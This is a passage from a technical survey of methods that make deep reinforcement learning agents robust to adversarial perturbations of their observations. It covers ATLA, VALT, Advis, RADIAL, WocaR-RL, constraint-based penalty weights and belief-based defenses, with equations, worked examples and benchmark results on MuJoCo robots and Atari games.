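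Alternating training may also fail to settle on a robust policy, as the three-state example shows. Suppose the attacker shows S2 in state S1, and S1 in the other two states. A memoryless agent can learn to read these labels in reverse and earn 1 at every step. The attacker's best reply is to show S1 in S1 and S2 in the other states, which cuts the return to zero. The agent then reverses its reading again, and the attacker returns to its first strategy. If each side keeps making its best reply, this cycle repeats and the agent never learns to choose between its actions with equal probability. Small updates make the swings less abrupt, but they don't guarantee that training will settle.

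Zhang and colleagues reported that ATLA "does reliably converge" on all their tasks, but returns varied widely between their own checkpoints on Hopper. The natural return of the ATLA agent with an LSTM and the penalty was 3,440 after a fifth of training, 1,161 after two fifths and 3,291 at the end. Its return under the RS attack fell from 3,181 after four fifths of training to 2,244 at the end. When Andam and colleagues reimplemented ATLA, they raised the attack budget gradually during training, which the original code did not do, and described this as important for convergence.

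Even if training converges, the agent may have learned to withstand only the attacker it trained with. Liang and colleagues observed that a PA-ATLA agent controlling Walker2d, a two-legged robot, hopped on one leg. It earned a high return under attack, but they thought the gait might indicate overfitting. An agent trained with their own method lowered its body instead, which looks like a more general way to avoid falling.

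A strange gait is weak evidence, but tests with other attacks give the suspicion some support. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agents that Andam and colleagues trained scored 3,736 against the strongest PA-AD attacker and 4,701 against the strongest SA-RL attacker, but only 1,624 against RS. Similarly, RS did more damage than the learned attack to only 5 of Zhang and colleagues' 28 agents, but 4 of those 5 were trained with ATLA. The pattern does not hold on HalfCheetah, where RS was the weakest of the three attacks on PA-ATLA.

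### An attacker taken from the agent's own critic

Nakanishi and colleagues kept the idea of a far-sighted attacker but avoided training it in the environment. Their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), starts from the observation that an actor-critic agent already has most of what the attacker needs. Showing ŝ in state s makes the agent draw an action from π(·|ŝ), and everything that follows depends on that action. The value of this choice to the attacker is therefore the agent's expected value with the sign reversed:

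$$Q_{\text{attacker}}(s,\hat s)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

This holds only if the agent's critic Q also expects attacks in the future. VALT therefore trains the critic toward a target that includes an attack at the next step. Without SAC's bonus for randomness, the target is:

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\nu(\cdot|s')}\ \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

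The true next state s′ comes from the replay buffer. The program then computes what observation the current attacker ν would show the agent in s′ and how the current agent would respond. No attack has to take place in the environment, and old experience remains usable because both the observation and the response are computed with the current attacker and agent.

To make learning more stable, Nakanishi and colleagues also softened the attacker. Instead of always choosing the worst observation, it chooses harmful ones more often:

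$$\nu(\hat s|s)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha\big),\qquad \hat s\in B(s)$$

Here V(s, ŝ) is the agent's expected value in state s when it observes ŝ. If one observation leads to a value of 6 and another to a value of 10, the attacker shows the first about 2.7 times as often as the second when α = 4, and about 55 times as often when α = 1. This kind of attacker shifts gradually as the critic changes, so it is less likely to jump back and forth between opposite strategies.

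One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to produce this distribution and restarts it from scratch every 1,000 or 2,000 steps so that it doesn't get stuck. The other, VALT-EPS, mixes random observations from B(s) with the worst one that two steps of PGD can find, so it needs no attacker network. The share of PGD observations rises gradually from zero to 100 percent during training. In both versions, the agent sees ŝ and learns to choose actions that have a high value in the true state s.

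VALT trained for 0.5 million steps on Hopper, 1 million on HalfCheetah, 1.5 million on Walker2d and 3 million on Ant, the same as ordinary SAC. The table gives the lowest return across eight kinds of attack, including SA-RL and PA-AD, for the median of eight training runs.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
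| SAC with PPO attacker | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

VALT clearly beat the agent with a separately trained attacker on every task except Hopper, and it used a fraction of the experience. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that the older approach has trouble keeping the two learners in balance. They had this trouble with their own agent and PPO attacker. When the attacker was always present, the agent became too pessimistic to learn, especially on Ant, so they applied the attack to only half of its experience.

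The table shows less benefit from VALT on the other two tasks. Ordinary SAC was already robust on Hopper, and the smoothness penalty alone gave the best result on Walker2d. VALT also used that penalty on every task except Walker2d, so the gains on HalfCheetah and Ant come from VALT and the penalty combined.

An accurate critic is also useful to a white-box attacker. In four of VALT's eight results, simple PGD guided by the agent's own critic did the most damage, more than the learned attackers.

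### Estimating attacks from ordinary experience

Andam and colleagues proposed adversarial importance sampling (Advis) in September 2026. The method uses episodes without attacks to estimate how an agent would have performed under attack, and it needs neither a learned attacker nor a special critic. It relies on importance sampling, a standard technique for evaluating one policy with data from another, which gives more weight to actions that the policy being evaluated would take more often and less weight to the others.

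Suppose an agent earns 1 for a good action and 0 otherwise. It takes the good action with probability 0.9, which an attack would lower to 0.7. In ten episodes without the attack, the agent typically earns 1 nine times. Weighting each of those nine episodes by 0.7/0.9 reduces the total from 9 to 7, an average of 0.7 per episode. This is the expected return under attack, calculated without running the attack.

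Advis applies the idea to whole episodes:

1. The agent plays normally, and the program records the states, actions and rewards.
2. Convex relaxation computes the range within which an attack could move the policy's average action in each state.
3. If the recorded action was better than average, Advis assumes that the attack moves the average as far from it as the range allows, which makes the action less likely. If it was worse than average, Advis assumes the closest possible average. RADIAL uses the same formula for these worst-case probabilities $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$.
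4. The program multiplies the probability ratios along the episode and uses the product to weight the episode's return $R_i$.

$$\rho^{(i)}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t|s_t)},\qquad \hat J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho^{(i)}R_i$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the N episodes. RADIAL uses each ratio only at its own time step, while Advis multiplies the ratios, so its estimate includes the combined effect of many attacked steps.

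The training loss can then maximize the estimated return under attack, penalize its squared difference from the natural return, or apply a penalty only when the return under attack is lower than the natural return. Andam and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

The multiplication also causes the main technical problem, which is that over 1,000 steps the weights can shrink toward zero or grow extremely large. In the example above, ten good actions in a row already have a weight of about 0.08. Andam and colleagues therefore raise the budget gradually and compute the weights over short windows of an episode. Their most stable estimator weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step and divides the weights by their sum over all episodes. This introduces some bias but makes the estimates vary much less.

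The estimate is a useful training signal, but it does not measure the return under the optimal attacker, so Andam and colleagues' description of some versions as unbiased needs qualification. The assumed average action in a state depends on which action the agent happened to take there, so the worst-case probabilities may not add up to 1 or correspond to any real attack. Whether an action counts as good also depends on values learned without attacks.

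The results were still good. Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps with feedforward networks and did not add the smoothness penalty to the other methods. Each cell gives the natural return, then the lowest return under 2,328 learned attackers.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
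| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the highest return under attack on all three tasks, though its natural return was the lowest of the four on Hopper and Walker2d. With a similar batch size, it took about 1.4 times as long to train as PPO, less than the other robust methods. Its robustness depends strongly on the budget, and under RS attacks on Walker2d its return fell from 3,190 at ε = 0.05 to 910 at ε = 0.1. Andam and colleagues did not test Advis on Ant, where ATLA had needed the most help.

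RaC-SA, a method from the same researchers that only adjusts the weight of the smoothness penalty, did better than Advis against the same number of learned attackers on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but worse on Hopper.

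## The view that training should optimize the worst-case return directly

Advis is one of several methods that estimate, without training an attacker, how much damage an attack could do. The agent's network is available during training, so these methods can use convex relaxation to bound the actions the agent might take on any observation in B(s), then estimate the consequences from experience the agent has already collected. A learned attacker may miss the worst attack and make the agent look safer than it is, whereas an estimate based on guaranteed bounds errs toward caution. Two earlier methods, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, established this approach. RADIAL makes the training loss pessimistic, and WocaR-RL learns a pessimistic value function.

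### RADIAL's pessimistic loss

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, trained agents on a weighted sum of the usual loss and an adversarial loss:

$$L=\kappa L_{\mathrm{usual}}+(1-\kappa)L_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

For PPO, the adversarial loss is PPO's own loss with different action probabilities. PPO judges an action by its advantage A(s, a), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. RADIAL gives each good action the lowest probability that any allowed perturbation could cause, and each bad action the highest:

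$$\hat\pi(a|s)=\begin{cases}\underline{\pi}(a|s) & \text{if } A(s,a)\ge 0\\[2pt] \overline{\pi}(a|s) & \text{if } A(s,a)<0\end{cases}$$

Suppose a policy draws a torque with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and convex relaxation shows that an attack can move the mean anywhere between −0.15 and 0.15. If the agent tried a torque of 0.3 and its advantage was +2, RADIAL uses a mean of −0.15, which makes the torque 0.53 times as likely, so the action counts as +1.07. If the advantage was −2, RADIAL uses a mean of 0.15, which makes the torque 1.45 times as likely, so the action counts as −2.91. Training can reduce both losses by narrowing the range of possible means, and the gain is largest where the advantage is large, so RADIAL acts like a smoothness penalty that takes rewards into account.

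A different loss worked better for DQN. It penalizes overlap between the range of possible Q-values for the action a that the agent took and the range for each worse action y:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}=\sum_y D_y\,\max\big\{0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\tfrac12 D_y\big\},\qquad D_y=\max\{0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\}$$

Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 10 that an attack could lower to 8, and "down" has a Q-value of 6 that an attack could raise to 8.5. The difference D is 4, so the loss is 4 × (8.5 − 8 + 2) = 10. A third action with a Q-value of 9.9 and an upper limit of 11.9 adds only about 0.4 to the loss, because confusing it with "up" would barely reduce the agent's return. SA-DQN instead applies the same margin between any two actions. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this forces nearly equal Q-values apart, and found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values in an episode of Freeway.

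The size of the margin matters a great deal, although half the difference was chosen for simplicity and not tuned. In RoadRunner, the natural return was 44,495 with half the difference, 20,385 with a quarter and 4,870 with three quarters.

RADIAL computes its advantages from play without an attack, so, like the RS attack, it evaluates each wrong action as if the attack would then stop. Andam and colleagues note that RADIAL accounts only for worst-case probabilities at each step, not for worst-case returns.

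### The greedy worst-case test

Oikarinen and colleagues also used convex relaxation to test agents that choose from a short list of actions. Their greedy worst-case reward (GWC) comes from playing an episode as follows:

1. The program computes the lowest and highest score that each action could get over B(s).
2. It keeps every action that could come out on top, meaning that its highest score is at least as large as every other action's lowest score.
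3. Among these, it takes the action that the agent's network rates worst on the true observation, and the game moves on.

An exhaustive test would try every sequence of possible actions, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Oikarinen and colleagues could run it only on the first 80 steps of Freeway. GWC matched the exhaustive test at three of five budgets. At the other two, it matched on 37 of 40 episodes and overestimated the worst-case return on the remaining three.

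The table gives their Atari results, averaged over 20 episodes. They trained the robust agents at ε = 1/255.

| Game | Agent | Natural return | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 | GWC, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary A3C | 21 | 21 | −17.9 | −21 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −19.8 | 21 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| BankHeist | Ordinary A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 115 | 0.5 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,130 | 1,197 |
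| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 1,345 |
| RoadRunner | Ordinary A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 350 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 45,770 |

Under PGD at 1/255, an ordinary A3C agent still won every point in Pong, but its GWC was the lowest possible score. This suggests a weakness that PGD missed, but it does not prove that a real attack could make the agent lose every point, because convex relaxation may count actions that no allowed perturbation can trigger. GWC also probably favors RADIAL, which trains the network to keep the relaxation's bounds tight.

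A high GWC does not guarantee a high worst-case return either, because the action that looks worst now may not do the most harm in the long run. In RoadRunner, RADIAL's GWC was even slightly higher than its natural return, though the difference is within the noise.

The evidence was weaker on robots, where GWC does not apply. Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL mainly with the MAD attack, under which it earned a return of 3,252 on Hopper. Stronger attacks by Liang and colleagues later reduced a RADIAL agent's return to 1,439 on the same task.

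RADIAL was also tested on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, to see whether its robustness carries over to new levels. In Fruitbot, ordinary PPO and RADIAL each scored about 26 on the full range of levels after training on 200 of them. Under a PGD attack at 5/255, ordinary PPO fell to 8.5, while RADIAL scored 25.8.

RADIAL also took less computing time to train. An Atari agent took 17 hours, including an initial phase of ordinary training, compared with 35 hours for SA-DQN on the same hardware. On the robots, interval bounds cut the computing time to about two thirds of SA-PPO's, but RADIAL trained for 4.1 million steps, roughly twice as many as SA-PPO used on Hopper and Walker2d.

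### WocaR-RL's worst-case critic

In 2022, Liang and colleagues proposed worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), which accounts for how perturbations affect future rewards. It adds three parts to an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or DQN.

The first part is a second critic, which estimates the worst-case value of each action. Let $\mathcal A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ be the set of actions that the attacker could trigger in the next state s′ by showing some observation in B(s′). The critic's target is:

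$$\underline{y}=r+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')$$

Suppose the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9. In the next state, the agent would normally take an action worth 8, but an allowed perturbation could make it take an action worth 2 instead. The ordinary target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and the worst-case target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If a third action is worth −5 but no allowed perturbation can trigger it, the worst-case target is still 2.8. WocaR-RL differs in this way from older methods for cautious agents, which guard against bad luck in the environment regardless of what the policy might do.

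Repeating this update converges to the worst-case value for the same reason that iterating the Bellman equation for the optimal attacker does. The update needs only a stored reward and next state, so it can reuse old experience. For robots, convex relaxation gives a range for each torque, and 50 steps of gradient descent search those ranges for the worst combination. Liang and colleagues report that this search took 18 percent of the training time.

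The second part uses the new critic to improve the policy. WocaR-PPO adds a multiple of the worst-case value to each action's advantage, while WocaR-DQN mixes ordinary and worst-case values in its target. If one action has an ordinary value of 10 and a worst-case value of 2, and another has values of 8 and 6, an agent using only ordinary values would choose the first. With equal weights, the averages are 6 and 7, so the agent learns to choose the second. The weight on the worst case starts at zero and rises during training, to 0.8 on three of the robots and 0.5 on Ant and in the Atari games.

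The third part is a smoothness penalty that counts more in states where a wrong action is costly. The weight is the difference between the best and worst Q-values:

$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle. Lin and colleagues had used a similar rule, based on action probabilities, to decide when to attack. The penalty also helps the worst-case critic. In the example above, if a smoother network made the action worth 2 impossible to trigger, the worst-case target would rise from 2.8 to 8.2.

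*TCRL* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that must also keep a safety cost below a limit. It trains a network to estimate the worst-case cost without building an attacker.

### What WocaR-RL achieved in 2022

Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-RL with earlier methods under random noise, MAD, RS and the two learned attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD. They trained 100 attackers for each learned attack. Each cell gives the natural return, then the lowest return under attack. The ATLA agents have memory and the smoothness penalty.

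| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,632 / 2,512 | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 / 2,674 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| ATLA | 6,157 / 2,576 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 / 3,840 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| WocaR-PPO | 6,032 / 4,269 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

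WocaR-PPO had the highest return under attack on all four tasks, and it used less experience than PA-ATLA. On Hopper, it took 2 million steps and 2.3 hours to train, compared with 5 million steps and 5.2 hours. On Ant, it took 7.5 million steps and 8.7 hours, compared with 10 million steps and 12.3 hours.

In the Atari games, WocaR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN scored nearly the same under PGD at 3/255, but their scores differed under PA-AD. In RoadRunner, both scored about 38,600 under PGD, while under PA-AD WocaR-DQN scored 8,239 and RADIAL-DQN scored 1,290. WocaR-DQN still lost more than four fifths of its natural return under PA-AD. WocaR-DQN took 18 hours to train, an hour longer than RADIAL-DQN.

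According to the appendix, WocaR-PPO used an LSTM in the robot comparison, while the ordinary PPO agents used feedforward networks. Experiments with ATLA had already shown that memory helps robust agents, so some of WocaR-PPO's lead over the methods without memory may come from the LSTM.

A larger dispute is over which part of WocaR-RL makes policies robust. Liang and colleagues removed the smoothness penalty and concluded that the worst-case critic was decisive. In 2026 tests by Andam and colleagues, however, WocaR-RL did badly on all three robots without a smoothness penalty and much better with one. The agents in these tests had no memory and faced far more attackers, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, the 2026 result suggests that identifying dangerous actions does little to protect an agent if perturbed observations can still easily push its network toward them.

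### Bounds that connect the methods

Andam and colleagues offered their two-term bounds on the lost return as an explanation of this pattern. With G as the return lost under the optimal attacker, the bound for RADIAL is:

$$G\ \le\ -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\ a\sim\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}}\big[A(s,a)\big]\;+\;\frac{2\gamma\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\big]$$

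Here $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the policy that results when the optimal attacker chooses the observations, and s ∼ π means that s is drawn from the states the unattacked agent visits. The first term is RADIAL's objective without PPO's limit on the size of updates. The second is the smoothness penalty, which accounts for the attacked agent drifting into other states.

The bound for WocaR-RL looks similar but explains less. Its first term contains the worst-case advantage $A_{\mathrm{wc}}$, which measures how much better an action is than the attacked policy's average:

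$$G\ \le\ -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\big]\;+\;\frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\big]$$

This first term equals −G by a standard identity for the difference between two policies, which Andam and colleagues use in their own proofs. Moving it to the left and dividing by two leaves the bound for the smoothness penalty alone. The inequality is correct but contains nothing new about WocaR-RL.

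Another result, which supports WocaR-RL better, is a lower bound on how much the worst-case return changes from one policy update to the next. The bound rises when the new policy favors actions with a high worst-case advantage under the old one, and falls when the new policy is sensitive to perturbations. The worst-case critic and the smoothness penalty therefore both help raise this bound.

### A learned penalty weight

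RaC-SA, which adjusts the weight of the smoothness penalty during training, belongs to a family of methods in which Andam and colleagues treat robustness as a constraint (RaC). The agent maximizes its natural return, while the estimated loss C(π) under attack must stay below a tolerance Δ. The standard way to solve such a problem is to introduce a multiplier λ:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J(\pi)-\lambda\big[C(\pi)-\Delta\big],\qquad \Delta=\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

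J is the natural return, $\pi_k$ is the current policy, and η is the share of its return that it may lose. After each batch of experience, λ changes by ν(C − Δ), where ν is a small step size, but never falls below zero. If the natural return is 4,000 and η is 20 percent, Δ is 800. An estimated loss of 1,300 then raises λ by 500ν, and an estimated loss of 600 lowers it by 200ν. A fixed penalty weight is the special case in which λ never changes.

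RaC-SA estimates the loss with the smoothness bound, and RaC-Radial uses the RADIAL bound. RaC-Mono, which is related to WocaR-RL, instead requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next. The program rescales the robustness gradient to the same length as the return gradient before multiplying it by λ, so that the large constants in the bounds don't overwhelm the natural return.

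Of the eight methods in the study, RaC-Radial had the highest worst measured return on Hopper (1,487) and Walker2d (4,644), and RaC-SA had the highest on HalfCheetah. RaC-Mono did well on HalfCheetah but scored only 1,603 on Walker2d, far below WocaR-RL with a fixed smoothness penalty. RaC-Mono's constraint may be too weak, because a fragile policy can satisfy it just by not getting worse.

The next table shows the return under the RS attack for three tolerances.

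| Task | Method | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper | RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

A tolerance of 20 percent was the most consistent choice. A stricter tolerance did not reliably make agents more robust, and RaC-Radial nearly failed on HalfCheetah at 10 percent.

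The tolerance does not predict the actual loss, however. The main results for RaC-SA use the best tolerance for each task. On HalfCheetah, with a tolerance of 50 percent, the agent lost only 4 percent of its natural return under the strongest attack. It lost 33 percent on Walker2d, with a tolerance of 10 percent, and 53 percent on Hopper, with a tolerance of 20 percent.

The likely reason is that the constraint is almost impossible to meet. The constant in the smoothness bound is so large that, at γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 20 percent requires an average total variation distance of at most 0.001, even for an agent with the highest possible value. If training rarely satisfies this, λ keeps rising to its upper limit. Andam and colleagues also had to choose that limit, from four values between 0.05 and 1. Once λ reaches it, the method comes close to using a fixed weight again, and some of its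 advantage may come from rescaling the gradients.

The extra training time was modest. On the same processors, training took 2.2 hours with the fixed penalty, 2.5 with RaC-SA, 2.8 with WocaR-RL plus the penalty, and 3.2 with RaC-Mono. WocaR-RL's worst-case critic therefore made training about a quarter longer than the fixed penalty alone. In the 2022 timings, however, WocaR-PPO was faster than SA-PPO.

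### Loose bounds and excessive pessimism

Convex relaxation is loose, so the worst-case critic also considers actions that no attacker could trigger. This can make its value estimates too low, and the error builds up because each target includes the estimate for the next state. If the relaxation adds an action in every state that is worth 0.1 less than the worst one an attacker could trigger, the estimated value ends up about 10 too low at γ = 0.99.

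Liang and colleagues accept that their critic estimates only a lower bound on the worst-case value. They argue that raising this bound still improves the agent, and that a tighter relaxation could improve it further. This argument is only partly convincing, because the bound can also rise when the relaxation tightens, even if the true worst case stays the same. They also show that the critic's estimates rose and fell with the return under the PA-AD attack during training on Walker2d and Ant. But the estimates were on a different scale because the program normalizes rewards, so the comparison gives little indication of how far they were below the true value.

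Oikarinen and colleagues offer more direct evidence that loose bounds can be good enough. They trained RADIAL-DQN with interval bounds and, separately, with a tighter relaxation that takes more compute. Under PGD at 1/255, the results were almost the same in Pong, BankHeist and Freeway, and in RoadRunner the interval bounds did better (44,445 compared with 34,160). But whether loose bounds are enough depends on the loss, since SA-DQN scored zero in BankHeist with interval bounds. One explanation is that RADIAL requires less separation between actions of similar value, so loose bounds distort its Q-values less.

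*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) supports the same point for a related method, which is applied after training and picks the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value. In a collision-avoidance task, loose and tighter bounds led to the same action more than 99 percent of the time for perturbation budgets below 0.1. However, choosing an action only requires ranking the Q-values correctly, while training a critic on its own estimates also requires the size of those estimates to be roughly right.

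This may be why WocaR-RL has been hard to transfer to SAC. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) reports that training collapsed as the budget grew, even with a tighter relaxation than interval bounds. A poor worst-case estimate led to a worse policy, which lowered the next estimate. Nakanishi and colleagues acknowledge that WocaR-DQN works well, so the problem does not affect every off-policy algorithm.

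Even perfect bounds would not remove the pessimism if the attacker were strong enough. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with a large enough perturbation set, every action in every state has the same minimal worst-case value. Even an accurate critic then gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. The paper's remedy is to train against attacks that leave a chosen share of the reward achievable. WocaR-RL also keeps some signal in this case because it mixes worst-case values with ordinary ones, but the agent then learns only from the ordinary values, which assume no attack.

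## The view that agents should infer the true state

Worst-case training becomes too pessimistic when it guards against situations that cannot occur, and an agent can rule some of these out by treating each observation as evidence about the true state. The attacker has to choose the observation from B(s), so the true state must be close to the observation, and the agent's earlier observations and actions narrow the possibilities further. On this view, an agent should work out which states could have produced an observation before it acts. Some methods maintain a belief about the true state, as the POMDP controller for the gridworld did. Others reconstruct the true state and pass it to an ordinary policy. An LSTM policy can learn to do something similar, but its training does not explicitly require it to represent the possible states.

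### What a false reading gives away

Suppose an agent moves along a line of numbered cells, and an attacker can shift its position reading by at most one cell. A reading of 4 means that the agent is in cell 3, 4 or 5. After a step to the right, it must be in cell 4, 5 or 6. If the next reading is 7, the agent must also be in cell 6, 7 or 8, so it can infer that it is in cell 6 even though both readings were wrong.

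A careful attacker would show 5 instead of 7, which leaves all three possibilities open. But an accurate sensor would also report 4 and then 5 if the agent had started in cell 4. On an open line, the agent can never distinguish an accurate sensor from one with a constant error of one cell. A belief therefore helps most against erratic attacks, and the agent can remain uncertain even when nobody attacks.

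### Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, built a defense on this idea. (They are not the Sun and Zheng who proposed PA-AD.) The agent keeps a set M of possible true states. After each action, it replaces M with every state that the action could lead to from a state in M. It then removes the states that could not have produced the new observation:

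$$M_{t+1}=\{s':\ p(s'|s,a_t)>0\ \text{for some}\ s\in M_t\}\ \cap\ B(\hat s_{t+1})$$

The agent then takes the action whose lowest value over the belief is highest:

$$a=\arg\max_{a}\ \min_{s\in M}Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the belief is {4, 5, 6} and cell 7 is a pit. Moving right is worth 9 in cell 4, 8 in cell 5 and −10 in cell 6, while waiting is worth 2 in each. Moving right has the higher average, 2.3, but an agent following the worst-case rule waits. If the belief narrowed to {4, 5}, the agent would move right.

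Without memory, the agent would have to consider every state in B(ŝ). Some of these can be as far as 2ε from the true state, because they and the true state can lie on opposite sides of the observation. Using history to shrink the set makes the rule less cautious. The method also applies the same rule to attacked observations in training and after deployment, whereas SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN choose actions from true states during training.

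### Why the values need not converge

The theoretical version of the algorithm repeats three steps. It computes the agent's policy π from the current Q-values, computes the attacker's best response ω to that policy, and updates every Q-value:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,Q\big(s',\pi(\omega(s'))\big)$$

With a fixed policy, this update is a contraction and converges. Here, the policy changes with the Q-values, and a small change in them can switch the agent to a very different action. Sun and Zheng give an example with two sets of Q-values that differ by at most 10. One set leads to an action worth 11 in the next state, and the other to an action worth 0. After one update, the two sets differ by 11γ, which is more than 10 if γ is above 10/11.

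This breaks the usual proof of convergence, but the values may still converge. In that example they do, because after the first round every update adds the same amount to all values and no longer affects the choice of action.

A small change to the earlier three-state example keeps the updates from ever settling. Let action A2 also earn 0.1 in S3, with γ = 0.99, and let the attacker show any state to an agent without memory. The agent then always takes the action whose lowest Q-value across the states is higher. If the Q-values describe an agent that always takes A1, the lowest value is 0 for A1 and 0.1 for A2, so the agent switches to A2. If they describe an agent that always takes A2, the lowest values are 36.6 for A1 and 36.3 for A2, so the agent switches back to A1.

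The neural-network versions use a different target:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\min_{m\in M}Q(m,a')$$

This update would be a contraction if each next state always had the same set M. But M depends on the agent's history, so the same state and action can have different targets at different times.

Sun and Zheng also bound how far the policy's value can fall below the best value achievable without an attack, even if the updates never converge. The bound is proportional to ε, but at γ = 0.99 it multiplies the error from a single update by 19,900, so it guarantees very little.

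### Learned beliefs for larger problems

Computing the exact belief requires the transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. For small continuous problems, Sun and Zheng's BP-DQN uses a recurrent network that tracks 30 "particles", each a guess at the true state. They trained this network on 30 episodes with random actions and random attacks.

For Atari, DP-DQN uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. DP-DQN starts from the attacked frame instead of pure noise and, without using history, produces four cleaned frames that serve as the belief. The method relies on pixel attacks producing frames the game could never show. For example, the white bar in Pong always has a gray level of 236, but an attack with a budget of 15/255 spreads its pixels between 221 and 251.

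The next table separates the effect of the worst-case rule from that of the belief. In the gridworld, the agent earns 200 for finding gold and loses 50 for reaching a bomb and 1 for each step.

| Task and attack | Worst-case rule only | Belief only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, PGD at 0.5 | −71 | 46 | 176 |
| Pong, PA-AD at 15/255 | −21 | 18.8 | 19.3 |

The gridworld agent needed both parts of the method, but in Pong almost all the benefit came from the diffusion model. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 28.8 both without an attack and under PA-AD at 15/255, while SA-DQN fell from 30 to 0. WocaR-DQN scored 21.6 under that attack, but only because it moved forward whatever it saw.

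The gridworld comparison with earlier methods is less informative, since SA-DQN scored only 21 and WocaR-DQN −63 even without an attack. DP-DQN is also slow. It processed 6.6 frames per second in Pong, compared with 502 for SA-DQN, though a faster diffusion model raised DP-DQN's speed to 93.

### Denoising before acting

A denoiser can also protect an existing policy without retraining it. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) puts two recurrent networks, a detector and a denoiser, in front of the policy. The detector learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations and flags an observation if any coordinate of its output differs too much from the input. The denoiser then replaces the flagged observation with an estimate of the true one. Xiong and colleagues recorded observations during normal operation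 and attacked the recordings afterward, so they could collect training data without making a robot fall.

The table compares this defense with ATLA under four kinds of attack. The attackers did not know about the detector or denoiser. Cells with two numbers give the natural return, then the lowest return under attack.

| Task | PPO, lowest under attack | PPO with denoiser | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
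| Hopper | 217 | 3,201 / 2,615 | 3,220 / 1,761 |
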